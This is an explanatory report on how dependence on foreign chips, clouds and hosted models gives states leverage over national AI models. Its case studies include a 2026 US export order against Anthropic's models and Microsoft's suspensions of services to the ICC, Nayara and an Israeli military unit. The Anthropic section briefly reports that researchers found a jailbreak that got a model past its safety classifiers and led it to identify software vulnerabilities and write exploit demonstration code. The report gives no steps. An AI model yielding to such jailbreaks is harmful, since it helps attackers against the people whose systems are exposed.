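# Does dependence on foreign chips and cloud services give other states a lever over national AI models?

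## What national models depend on, and what a lever over them is

A national AI model is one that a government builds, funds or adopts as its country's own. Dozens of countries now have at least one, usually a large language model, which is trained on large amounts of text to write and answer questions. *Sovereign Large Language Models* (2025), a review of these projects, lists data protection, national security and better results on local tests among the reasons for building them. Most of these models run on chips that American companies design, and some run in data centres that American companies operate. This gives outsiders a possible lever, meaning the ability to observe, limit or stop a model because they control something it needs.

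Governments and vendors speak more often of "sovereign AI" than of "national models". *Securing the Future of Trusted Semiconductor Supply Chains*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, calls "sovereign AI" ill-defined because the degree of control that governments seek under it varies widely. "National model" is a more modest label that identifies who backs the model but leaves open who can switch it off.

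Developers train a language model by using a cluster of computers to adjust billions of numbers, called weights, until the model predicts text well. The weights then stay fixed, and running the model means using them to compute an answer to each request. Both training and running need graphics processing units, or GPUs, which are chips that do huge numbers of multiplications at once. Training a large model takes hundreds or thousands of GPUs for weeks or months. Running it can take far fewer, but it needs them for as long as anyone uses the model. The weights are stored as a file. The developer of an open-weight model lets anyone download that file and run the model on their own machines. A hosted model stays on the servers of its developer or a cloud company, and users reach it over the internet.

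### Watching through a hub and shutting others out of it

The political scientists Farrell and Newman described this kind of power in *Weaponised interdependence* (2019), before most national models existed. They observed that global networks of payments and data grow unevenly. Newcomers connect to whoever already has the most connections, because that is cheaper and more useful, so traffic ends up flowing through a few intermediaries, most of them in rich countries and especially in the United States. Businesses built these hubs for efficiency, but a state with legal authority over a hub can use it for other purposes. It can collect the information that passes through the hub, which Farrell and Newman call the "panopticon effect", or limit or penalise others' use of the hub, which they call the "chokepoint effect".

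The distinction carries over to AI. Oversight use of a dependence means using it to see or check what a model or chip is doing, which corresponds to the panopticon effect. Coercive use means using it to deny service, or to threaten to, in order to change behaviour, which corresponds to the chokepoint effect. The match is imperfect because Farrell and Newman had in mind a state that watches its adversaries without asking them, whereas parties to an AI safety agreement might consent to being watched. Oversight and coercion also overlap in practice. A government that can see which customer runs what also knows whom to cut off, and a country that lets a foreign supplier inspect its machines has to trust that the supplier will only inspect them. A state's sovereignty cost is the control over its own systems that it gives up by accepting an outside check or supplier.

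Two technical methods are mainly tools for oversight. Remote attestation is a signed statement by a machine about its hardware and software, which someone elsewhere can check. Location verification is any method of checking where a chip is after it has been sold.

To shut another country out of a network, a state needs a suitable domestic institution as well as authority over the network's hub. Farrell and Newman compared internet traffic with payment messages between banks, which pass through a cooperative called SWIFT. In payments, the United States and its allies could both obtain the data and shut a country out. On the internet, the United States could require American companies to hand over information, but in 2019 it had no domestic institution through which to demand another state's exclusion. That gap is much smaller for AI, because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part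 of the US Commerce Department, runs American export controls, which require a government licence to send certain goods or technology abroad.

### What stops when a supplier withdraws

*AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides the AI supply chain into 14 layers and 137 elements. Four layers explain most of what happens to a model when a foreign supplier pulls out, and a withdrawal takes effect at a very different speed in each.

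Dependence is most complete when a foreign developer hosts the model. If the developer closes a government's account, the government immediately loses access to the model and to any customised version on the same servers, because it never held the weights. It keeps its own documents, its instructions to the model and the software it wrote around them, and it can point that software at another model if it has one ready. In June 2026 a US export-control order led Anthropic, the American developer of Claude, to switch off its two most capable models, in a single weekend according to Axon Partners Group's *The Sovereignty Paradox*.

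A national model on a foreign company's cloud is better placed, provided a copy is stored elsewhere. The country's own developers control the weights but rent the machines, so training and public service stop at once if the cloud company suspends the account. *Weaponised interdependence in a bipolar world* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2025) treats an accident as a hint of the effect. On 7 December 2021, an outage at one Amazon data centre in Virginia froze banking apps, warehouses and security cameras across the eastern United States. If the developers have the weights and training data stored elsewhere, they can restart on other GPUs, perhaps within days if they find free capacity and much later if they do not. Without a copy, they lose the model along with the service.

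Finding that capacity is easier in some countries than in others. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) lists two domestic companies, KT Cloud and NHN Cloud, alongside the American providers in South Korea. Its entry for Indonesia lists cloud regions of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and AI infrastructure that the telecoms company Indosat announced with Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market for AI chips. Encryption does little to reduce dependence on these providers. As S&P Global's *Compute sovereignty* explains, it keeps data unreadable to unauthorised parties, but a cloud company can stop hosting a model without reading it.

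If a country owns its chips, losing the chip maker's support harms its model slowly. Firmware is the low-level software, supplied and signed by the maker, that a chip needs to start and run. Drivers are the programs through which the rest of the machine's software uses the chip. Copies of both are already on the machines, so the model should keep answering after support ends, unless the maker can also stop chips remotely, which was the question behind China's 2025 inquiry into Nvidia. Updates, repairs and replacements would end at once. Security holes would then stay open, newer kinds of model might run badly or not at all on old drivers, and each GPU that failed would leave the cluster smaller. Training, which needs many chips working together, would probably suffer long before everyday use did. A government that runs a foreign open-weight model at home could also keep using it without the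 developer's support, since the developer cannot recall a file that others have already downloaded.

Software makes it hard to leave Nvidia even before any dispute. Most AI developers write for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, which works only on Nvidia's chips. The Japanese columnist 林 (2026), in *ソブリンAIにおけるNVIDIAの92％シェア分析と各国の独自LLM基盤整備に向けた選択肢*, argues that publicly funded projects are especially prone to this dependence, because their managers cannot risk a conspicuous delay and so avoid less proven chips. Once engineers have tuned a model to one system, each later upgrade costs less on the same system.

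Export controls usually block sales of new chips, which makes a country fall behind but doesn't stop the systems it already runs. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* estimates that the world's AI computing capacity has grown 3.3 times a year since 2022. If that pace held, a country whose stock of chips froze today would have less than a third of its present share of world capacity after one year, and less than a tenth after two. Better methods can reduce this loss. The same report notes that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, an open model, comes close to xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with almost 90 times fewer weights. A country with a frozen stock of chips could therefore still build useful new models, though they probably wouldn't keep up with the leading ones.

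Other sellers could fill little of the gap. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's index. The main Chinese alternative is Huawei, and Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Without foreign memory chips, that figure could be around 1% by 2028.

### Who owns the computing

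A data centre can stand in one country, belong to a company from another and run on chips from a third. Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu (2025), in *AI Compute Sovereignty*, therefore measure control at three levels: the territory where the AI hardware is located, the nationality of the companies that own the data centres, and the nationality of the chip suppliers. They examined nine cloud companies, three each from the United States, China and Europe, which together hold about 70% of the world market. Their unit of analysis is the cloud region, a cluster of large, connected data centres.

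AI computing looks fairly spread out by territory, but less so by ownership. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that 132 of 225 cloud regions had AI chips. Those 132 regions were in 33 countries, 24 of which had chips suited to training. The United States hosted 26 of the regions, China 22 and the European Union 27. According to The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded from global AI*, American companies operated 87 of the 132, Chinese companies 39 and European companies six. Foreign companies must therefore run at least 21 of the 27 regions in the EU. Nvidia supplied most of the chips the researchers found.

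The OECD points out in *The geography of AI compute*, its account of the same method, that these counts record which types of chip a region offers but not how many. A region with a handful of GPUs counts the same as an enormous one. The census also leaves out small national cloud companies, whose machines may matter a good deal to a national model.

Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, collected 775 existing and planned data-centre projects outside the United States, up to the third quarter of 2024. American companies operated only 18% of the projects but accounted for 48% of the investment, and for 56% of the investment in projects with a reported AI purpose. Chinese companies accounted for 5% of the investment. The researchers could not identify an operator for 36% of the investment, so the American share may well be higher than 48%, and they warn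 that public information on Chinese projects is thin. They add that a government may claim legal authority over its own companies' facilities abroad, but its actual control depends on enforcement, the company's cooperation and existing treaties.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) counts AI chips by owner, converting each into its equivalent in H100s, an Nvidia GPU used as a common yardstick. At the end of 2025 Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle together held 71% of the world total, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone had about a quarter. Chinese companies had just over 5%, excluding smuggled chips and computing they rent abroad. The figures cover only ownership. Many of the American companies' chips are in other countries, and outside customers use a large part of them.

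Dependence at the chip level is even higher for national models. The market research firm Counterpoint Research studied more than 170 models from 55 countries other than the United States and China, and found that Nvidia had a 92% share (Einstein, 2026, *NVIDIA Dominates With 92% Share in Counterpoint Research's Sovereign AI LLM Index*). AMD followed with 4.1% and Cerebras with 1.7% (박, 2026, *세계 각국 소버린 AI, 엔비디아에 종속"…한국은 예외?*). Both are also American, so three companies under US export law supply about 98% of the market. According to Einstein, governments are moving the hosting of their models to their own countries but still getting the chips from abroad.

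A similar pattern appears in a wider set of projects. *The Rise of Sovereign AI* (2026), an index by the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), tracks more than 170 national infrastructure and model projects. More than three-fifths disclose a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those, or about half of all projects, involve an American company. The share with no disclosed foreign partner rose from 31% to 37% after the index came out in April 2026. American vendors now sell "sovereign" products, but Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* concludes that these often rearrange a country's dependence without ending it.

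Countries have some choice over which foreign suppliers they depend on. Lehdonvirta and colleagues mapped the data centres of the six largest American and Chinese cloud companies as of October 2023. They found that countries with a history of conflict with either power were much less likely to host that power's providers, even after accounting for trade. They read this as a sign that governments choose their hubs deliberately. Brookings (2026) recommends "managed interdependence", in which a government maps its dependencies layer by layer and spreads them over several suppliers. This is much easier for clouds, where American and Chinese companies compete for customers, than for chips, where Huawei's output is comparatively small.

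### What four national models run on

The Technology Innovation Institute, a government research centre in Abu Dhabi, trained its Falcon 180B model in 2023 using up to 4,096 Nvidia GPUs on Amazon's cloud. If Amazon had closed the account midway, training would have stopped. The institute then published the weights, so Amazon cannot shut down copies that run outside its cloud.

Two Swiss federal universities and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released Apertus in 2025. They trained it on Alps, a public supercomputer with more than 10,000 Nvidia chips, so they did not need a foreign cloud. They still need firmware, drivers and, eventually, new chips from abroad.

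The Finnish company Silo AI and the University of Turku trained Poro 34B on LUMI, a supercomputer in Finland shared by a consortium of European countries. LUMI uses AMD's GPUs, so Poro's developers did not depend on Nvidia or CUDA, but AMD needs the same American export licences as Nvidia. AMD bought Silo AI in 2024.

The South Korean startup Moreh also used AMD chips to build Llama-3-Motif-102B, starting from weights published by the American company Meta. Korea has gone further in developing its own chips for running finished models. Counterpoint reports that Rebellions, a Korean chip designer that works with the phone company SK Telecom, is gaining market share. Korean developers still rely mostly on American GPUs for training.

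## The June 2026 US order that cut foreigners off from Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The developers of Falcon, Apertus, Poro and Motif hold their own weights, whereas users of a hosted model have only an account with its provider. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to block foreigners from using its two most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. About five hours later no customer in any country could use them, and Fable 5 remained unavailable until 1 July. The research firm Gartner called this the first time a government had blocked an AI model that customers were already using, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026).

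### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share one underlying model but have different safeguards. Mythos 5 is unusually good at finding flaws in software and writing code to exploit them, so Anthropic gave it only to a small number of organisations in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. The public got Fable 5, which runs behind classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each exchange and block requests that appear to seek help with an attack. Anthropic deliberately set the classifiers to block many harmless requests too, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

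On the evening of 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that also sells access to its models, called US officials. Its researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. At least five other companies called that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

Accounts of the Friday differ. An official told Axios that the government spent hours early in the day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. Someone at Anthropic described a call at 1 p.m. Washington time in which the company got 90 minutes to take both models down but no details of the threat. Both models were still running when a Commerce Department letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., the time given in Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). By about 10 p.m.,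 users had lost access to Fable 5.

### The legal instrument and the stated reason

BIS can send a single company a private "is informed" letter telling it that it needs a licence for a particular kind of export. BIS does not have to publish a rule first. Its head, Jeffrey Kessler, later told Congress that the other departments that review licence applications need not sign off either, as S&P Global (2026) reported. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter to Anthropic. He required a licence before the company sent either model "to any destination worldwide" or gave it to a foreign person anywhere, according to the copy that Bloomberg quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). He also threatened criminal and civil penalties.

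The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), identified two legal grounds in the letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and the other is a regulation on items that might reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Consistent with the regulation, Lutnick wrote that such users might get hold of the models, according to the Reuters report in the Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic complained that the letter contained no specifics and that officials had described the jailbreak to it only orally.

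A worldwide ban is an odd response to a worry about a few countries, and Mayer Brown knew of no precedent for it. The ban was also hard to reconcile with President Trump's executive order of 2 June, which set up a voluntary scheme for testing powerful models before release and expressly ruled out mandatory licensing.

Lawyers also doubted that Anthropic was exporting anything. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, explains that US rules treat giving a foreigner controlled technology as an export, even inside the United States, but only if the technology itself changes hands, as when someone passes on source code. Someone using Fable 5 gets answers but never sees the weights or the code. Mayer Brown adds that BIS had published opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export. Congress was also considering a bill to give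 BIS power over remote access, which suggests that BIS did not already have it.

Commerce could reply that a user who asks enough questions can train a rival model on the answers, a technique called distillation. The essay counters that the rules on foreigners inside the United States already exempt compiled software, even though a patient engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

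These doubts made no difference that night, because a company facing criminal penalties will usually comply first. Legion LegalTech, a customer with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June, and Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later.

Anthropic cut off Americans as well because it could not tell who was foreign. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign staff, so blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough. The company said that it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time and that the order took effect at once. Many requests also reach Claude through other companies' software, where Anthropic may not be able to see who the user is. This makes sorting by nationality harder still, a difficulty that the law firm Greenberg Traurig raised in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

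### Who lost access, and how it came back

Allied governments and firms lost the same two models as everybody else, which was probably just an inconvenience for most of them. Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, kept running, and customers could turn to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 or to Chinese models. Fable 5 had been public for three days, so few organisations can have built much on it. The most exposed were those whose software adopts the newest model automatically. Before sending work to a replacement, they had to check that their contracts and data rules allowed it.

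Cyber-defenders lost more because an older model could not fully replace Mythos 5, which Anthropic describes as better than any other model at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.

Americans got access back first. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to more than 100 US institutions, including their foreign employees, and to its own foreign staff (Semafor, *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*, 2026). He did not mention Fable 5, and foreign governments and companies still had no date for regaining access to either model. US officials had worried that some of Anthropic's existing partners, reportedly including a South Korean telecoms company, were too close to China. On the same day OpenAI released its newest model, GPT-5.6, only to a short list of government-approved partners.

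Lutnick withdrew the 12 June controls entirely on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic said on 30 June that it was still coordinating with the government over foreign Glasswing partners' access to Mythos 5, although no licence requirement remained.

In exchange, Anthropic committed to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity, according to Lutnick's letter. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. The law firm Spencer Fane noted in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) that he set no precise criteria for judging either condition and gave the company no right of appeal.

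Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. It also blocks more harmless coding requests, which go to Opus 4.8 instead. Foreign users therefore got back a slightly more restricted model, on terms agreed by Washington and the company.

Meanwhile, Anthropic promised the US government earlier access to powerful new models and their safeguards, threat reports before publication, and computing power for government testing. Using the lever coercively thus increased the US government's oversight, but not that of other governments.

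### The reaction abroad

Days before the order, the European Commission had proposed rules to reduce the EU's dependence on foreign cloud and AI companies, and many European politicians took the shutdown as proof that the rules were needed. Renew Europe, the liberal group in the European Parliament, condemned the shutdown on 15 June in *The suspension of access to Anthropic's frontier AI models* (2026). The French MP Philippe Latombe called it a clear case of a "kill switch". In *The Anthropic episode* (2026), the legal scholar Christakis recorded similar alarm from the nationalist Jordan Bardella, the centrist Gabriel Attal and the left-wing leader Jean-Luc Mélenchon. A Commission spokesman was more measured, saying that the episode illustrated the need for technological sovereignty and that security measures should not discriminate against partners. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney,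 concluded, "It is never a good idea to have one option."

There is less evidence from Asia. Asian technology executives used the disruption to promote their own models, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, but Reuters named none of them. Five US senators wrote in a letter of 3 August that the share price of a Chinese AI lab on a US trade blacklist had roughly doubled after the suspension (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026). Investors may have expected the lab to win customers from Anthropic, but the senators offered no evidence that it did.

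On 16 July Secretary of State Marco Rubio sent American diplomats around the world a cable, seen by Reuters, on how to answer such talk. Rubio, who did not mention Anthropic, wrote that pausing narrow uses of a technology or asking for a 30-day test before release is not a kill switch, and that "There is no government 'magic button.'" He said of the AI infrastructure that American companies build for other countries, "They build it. It's yours." He told diplomats to oppose "digital sovereignty" measures, to present American AI products as the best available, and to describe building rival systems from scratch as a waste of time and resources.

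### Was it a kill switch?

The answer depends on whether "kill switch" refers to a power or to a purpose. European critics are right about the power, at least for hosted models. Christophe Grudler, a French member of the European Parliament, told Reuters that the United States "holds a real 'kill-switch' over essential technologies". Because of one letter, Anthropic withdrew two models from every country in an evening, and Washington did not consult its allies. Rubio is correct that no official pressed a button, since Anthropic switched the models off itself, but it did so under threat of prosecution, and the distinction is unimportant to a user in Paris. His cable also described the order poorly. Lutnick had barred every foreigner from every use of the models unless Anthropic first obtained a licence, rather than pausing narrow uses.

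The critics' claim that Washington was aiming at Europe is weaker. Christakis points out that officials first asked Anthropic to withdraw the models for everyone, including Americans. When that failed, they had no quick legal way to order it. Emergency economic powers require the president to declare an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad, and the Defense Production Act is mainly a tool for directing production. Export law was ready to use, but it only allows restrictions on foreigners. On this reading, officials banned foreigners because that was the only restriction they could impose quickly. The shutdown also hit American users just as hard, which suggests that Europe was not the target.

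That fits 12 June well but 26 June less well, because when the government had to choose who got Mythos 5 back first, it chose American institutions. Still, Washington demanded nothing from any foreign government in return for access. Unlike the US sanctions that put an International Criminal Court prosecutor's Microsoft-hosted email at risk, the Anthropic order named no foreign target, which is why Chavez (2026), in *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm*, calls it a general withdrawal from foreign markets.

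The US government's best defence of the order is safety. Officials had been warned that users could trick a public model into helping attackers, and Christakis thinks European authorities would have come under the same pressure to act. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) reports that David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, wrote that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026) quotes a source close to the company who denied any refusal. The length of the ban suggests that the concern was sincere. It lasted 18 days, and Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) reports that an official said on the first day that the models had to stay locked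 until the government had hardened its own systems, perhaps within a few weeks.

The evidence on the jailbreak itself is much less favourable to the government. Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. When Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese open-weight model, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. If these results are right, the ban did not keep anything in Amazon's report from Chinese military intelligence, because a Chinese model could already provide it.

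Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but outsiders broadly agreed with it. Katie Moussouris, who runs the company Luta Security and had read Amazon's report, thought the government's response was far out of proportion. More than 80 security executives and experts asked Lutnick to lift the restrictions.

On 18 June four members of the House, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick asking for the technical evaluations behind the order (Office of Representative Liccardo, 2026). Kessler told Congress in July that the decision rested on the government's own assessment, not on a phone call, and said that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation makes such assessments. Anthropic says that researchers from the centre tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. That judgement is hard to reconcile with a worldwide ban.

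The order also had drawbacks for Washington, which runs a programme to sell American AI abroad. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the administration, said that cutting off all foreigners so abruptly showed that officials no longer took the programme's strategy seriously, according to Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026). The five senators feared that companies and governments would hedge by adopting Chinese models. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, agreed that open Chinese models make an attractive back-up for some uses. But he thought no other country was close enough to the United States in chips or data centres to make the administration hesitate. The drawbacks are therefore real but probably too small to rule out another order.

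### What it means for a country that holds its own weights

Lutnick's letter worked because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were hosted foreign models, and one company could cut off every customer. The order did not affect Apertus or Poro. A national chatbot that passes its users' questions to a hosted foreign model is as exposed as any other customer.

A ministry that runs an American company's weights under licence would keep the version it had but could lose access to the next one. The Harvard essay doubts that using a hosted model is an export, but accepts that giving someone access to the weights probably does release technology. Commerce would therefore have a stronger legal case for blocking a transfer of weights than it had for blocking access to Fable 5. The Biden administration wrote a rule on exports of weights, and although the Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025, Washington could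 use it as a draft for a new one. Weights that anyone can download are safer, because US export rules exempt software that its makers have already distributed widely.

Commerce's reasoning could also affect countries that trained their own models. If using a model over the internet counts as an export, then using a rented American computer over the internet might count too. Mayer Brown warns that BIS could extend the argument to a wide range of cloud services. Countries that train or run their national models on an American cloud should take that risk seriously, even though no court has endorsed the theory. Kessler told Congress that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of models.

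Holding a model's weights lets a country keep its service running but does not give it the best model. A government with a weaker model of its own would have kept its chatbot in June but lost Mythos 5, the strongest tool available for finding holes in its hospitals' and banks' software before attackers did. Christakis therefore rejects the idea that Europe is better off without such models. The allies' conduct supports this conclusion. While their politicians talked of independence, some G7 leaders reportedly discussed a trusted-partner channel that would restore access for vetted allies and firms, and EU officials later repeated the request.

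## The disputes over Microsoft's services to the ICC, Nayara Energy and an Israeli military unit

The June order against Anthropic took two models away from everyone, whereas in each of three 2025 disputes a single customer lost services from Microsoft. Only the Israeli case involved AI services. The ICC and Nayara Energy lost email and office software. But a national model on a foreign cloud is held in the same kind of account, under the same kind of contract, as a prosecutor's mailbox or a refinery's files.

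### The prosecutor's mailbox

The International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague tries individuals for war crimes and crimes against humanity. The United States is not a member. In 2024 the court issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. President Trump responded in February 2025 with Executive Order 14203, which his administration used to sanction the court's chief prosecutor, Karim Khan. The sanctions barred American companies from providing services to him. *Trump's sanctions on ICC's chief prosecutor have halted tribunal's work* (AP, 15 May 2025) reported that Khan had lost access to his email and bank accounts. He moved to Proton, a Swiss email provider.

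Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said in June that the company's measures had "in no way included the termination of services to the ICC", according to heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court*. He did not deny that Khan had lost his own account. According to Techzine's *Microsoft denies having suspended any services to ICC*, he said Microsoft stayed in contact with the court while "disconnecting" it. Satariano and Smialek (2025) reported that Microsoft said it had suspended the account in consultation with the court and had since changed its policy.

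These accounts conflict less than the headlines suggested. Khan lost his mailbox because of a US sanctions order, and the court kept its other Microsoft services. It is still unclear how freely the court took part in the decision. If its managers feared losing everything they ran on Microsoft's software, they had good reason to give up one mailbox.

A national model could survive sanctions on one person fairly easily. If the director of a public AI institute lost a cloud account, other staff with administrator rights could keep the model running. Sanctions on the institute itself would be far more serious, and the ICC's later history gives some idea of how they might work.

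### From one mailbox to the whole court

The court decided to replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, open-source software developed by a company that the German federal government owns (heise online, *International Criminal Court Kicks Out Microsoft*). Anyone may copy and run openDesk's code, so no supplier can withdraw it. The change took about a year. In September 2026 the deputy prosecutor, Nazhat Shameem Khan, told the Financial Times that the court had made the switch, found workarounds for banking and health insurance, and begun paying staff months in advance in case sanctions disrupted payroll (Reuters, *ICC deputy prosecutor says court insulated against US sanctions, FT reports*, 2026). A day earlier, the Russian newspaper Vedomosti had written that Microsoft, not the court, ended the relationship. Khan's account is more credible, since she works at the court and the move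 to openDesk had been public for months.

On 9 October 2026 the United States put the International Criminal Court itself on its sanctions list. The listing freezes any property of the court that Americans hold and bars Americans from dealing with it. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the aim was "crippling its ability to operate", according to Xinhua's *U.S. sanctions International Criminal Court* (2026). But on the same day the Treasury issued four general licences, which are exemptions that companies can use without applying. One allows whatever is necessary to keep the court running for 180 days, until early April 2027. Another covers "Telecommunications and Enterprise Software", according to the Treasury notice reproduced on the blog Mr. Sanctions. The Russian state outlet Sputnik, summarising the Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant, reported that this licence lets American IT companies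 supply, develop and maintain software for the court, and that it has no end date.

The State Department said the 180 days would give the court's member countries time to show progress in resolving American complaints. Washington was thus plainly using the dependence to coerce, because it attached a deadline and a demand, which it had not done with the order against Anthropic.

It is odd, then, that the Treasury exempted software, one of the things the court depended on most. An ICC official has said that more than 90% of the court's work relied directly or indirectly on American companies at the start of 2025. A State Department spokesperson told de Volkskrant that the United States often grants such exemptions when they suit its economic and security interests. The Treasury may have wanted to avoid alarming European public bodies, which buy a great deal of American software and would have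 noticed if the court's computers had stopped. This is a guess, but it fits the cable in which Rubio, three months earlier, told diplomats to promote American technology and deny that a kill switch exists.

The exemption offers only limited reassurance to a government with a model on an American cloud. James Patrick Sexton, a sanctions researcher, points out in the Asser Institute's *US sanctions against the ICC* (2026) that Washington can revoke the licences at any time. The licences also may not cover model training. If the United States sanctioned an agency that rented GPUs to train a model, the agency would depend on the Treasury either counting rented computing as "enterprise software" or issuing a separate licence for it.

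Some companies acted before the Treasury did. In September 2026, before the listing, the Dutch firm ProcoliX, which sells cloud services and secure email, gave up its contracts with the court for fear of American sanctions, according to the Russian trade outlet CNews. Sexton uses the word "overcompliance" for companies obeying sanctions that do not strictly bind them. The EU could use its Blocking Statute to forbid European companies from following the American measures and to fine those that did. Sexton doubts that this would work, because a company that had to choose between a European fine and losing access to the American financial system would usually pay the fine. He would rather see the Dutch government guarantee to protect companies that keep serving the court.

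ProcoliX apparently withdrew because it feared American penalties, even though counts of data centre ownership would class it as European. This suggests that choosing a domestic cloud company may not free a country from American leverage, though ProcoliX is a small firm and evidence about one firm's motives is thin. A model that runs on a state's own supercomputer, as Switzerland's does, has no commercial host that could withdraw under such pressure.

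### Nayara Energy and the EU's sanctions

Nayara Energy runs a refinery in India that can process 400,000 barrels of oil a day. The EU included Nayara in a package of sanctions against Russia on 18 July 2025, mainly because the Russian oil company Rosneft owns 49.13% of it. Microsoft then suspended its services to Nayara. Outlook Business' *Microsoft Suspends Services to Russia-Backed Nayara, Firm Turns to India's Rediff* reported that employees lost access to Outlook and Teams, and that the company turned to the Indian firm Rediff for email in the meantime. Nayara also complained that Microsoft was withholding Nayara's data and tools for which it held fully paid licences, according to PTI's *Microsoft suspends services to Nayara co sues firm in Delhi High* (2025).

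In this case the pressure came from the EU, although Microsoft is American and the customer Indian. Nayara argued that nothing in Indian or American law justified the suspension, and that it rested "solely on Microsoft's unilateral interpretation" of the EU's measures (WorldECR's *EU-sanctioned Indian refiner sues Microsoft over service suspension* (2025)). Microsoft did not publicly explain its legal reasoning. But it provides its European cloud services through companies with headquarters in Europe, which must obey EU sanctions. A cautious lawyer might well have advised it to suspend the service before settling whether the sanctions required it. A government can therefore have some hold over a cloud company's customers elsewhere if the company does a lot of business in that government's territory.

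Nayara sued in the Delhi High Court, claiming a breach of contract. On 28 July the court issued notice, formally requiring Microsoft to respond. Microsoft restored the services two days later, shortly before the judge was due to hear the case, ending an outage of less than twelve days. According to IANS's *Microsoft restores services to Russian oil firm Nayara Energy after court* (2025), Microsoft said it was discussing "service continuity" with the EU. Nayara withdrew its petition, and according to WorldECR the court allowed it to return if the problem recurred.

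Because the case ended so early, no judge decided whether the EU's sanctions excused Microsoft. It is also uncertain whether the lawsuit brought the services back. The timing suggests that it helped, and Indian courts can give orders to Microsoft's Indian subsidiary. But EU officials may also have reassured the company in the same few days. Either way, a country with a large market and functioning courts has its own lever over a cloud company, while a small country whose users bring in little revenue has less to bargain with.

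Nayara had bigger problems than losing its software. It had to run the refinery below capacity because shipowners wanted to end their contracts and it was short of fuel storage, according to Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025). Email is also easy to replace. For a model developer, the effect of losing an account for the same twelve days would depend on what the model was doing. Developers save copies of a model at intervals during training, so an interrupted run could resume from the last copy once the account reopened, late but otherwise undamaged. A public chatbot would be offline throughout unless its developers had kept a copy elsewhere. Microsoft tells customers that they may copy their data out at any time, but Nayara complained that the suspension had locked it out.

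### Microsoft's review of the Israeli military's account

On 6 August 2025 the Guardian, working with the magazine +972 and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was using Microsoft's cloud, Azure, to store and process vast numbers of Palestinians' phone calls. Microsoft (2025) announced nine days later that its standard terms prohibit this type of use and that the law firm Covington & Burling would review the allegations. On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company had "ceased and disabled" certain subscriptions of the Israeli defence ministry, including specific cloud storage and AI services. No government had ordered Microsoft to do this, and Smith, who said that "Microsoft is not a government or a country", presented it as a company's decision about what to sell.

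In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Smith wrote that Microsoft reached its conclusion without looking at the ministry's data, because it had promised customers not to access their content in this type of investigation. Reviewers instead read Microsoft's own financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. These records supported parts of the Guardian's report by showing how much Azure storage the ministry was using in the Netherlands and that it was using AI services. Smith thanked the newspaper, whose sources outside Microsoft had information the company could not obtain under its privacy commitments.

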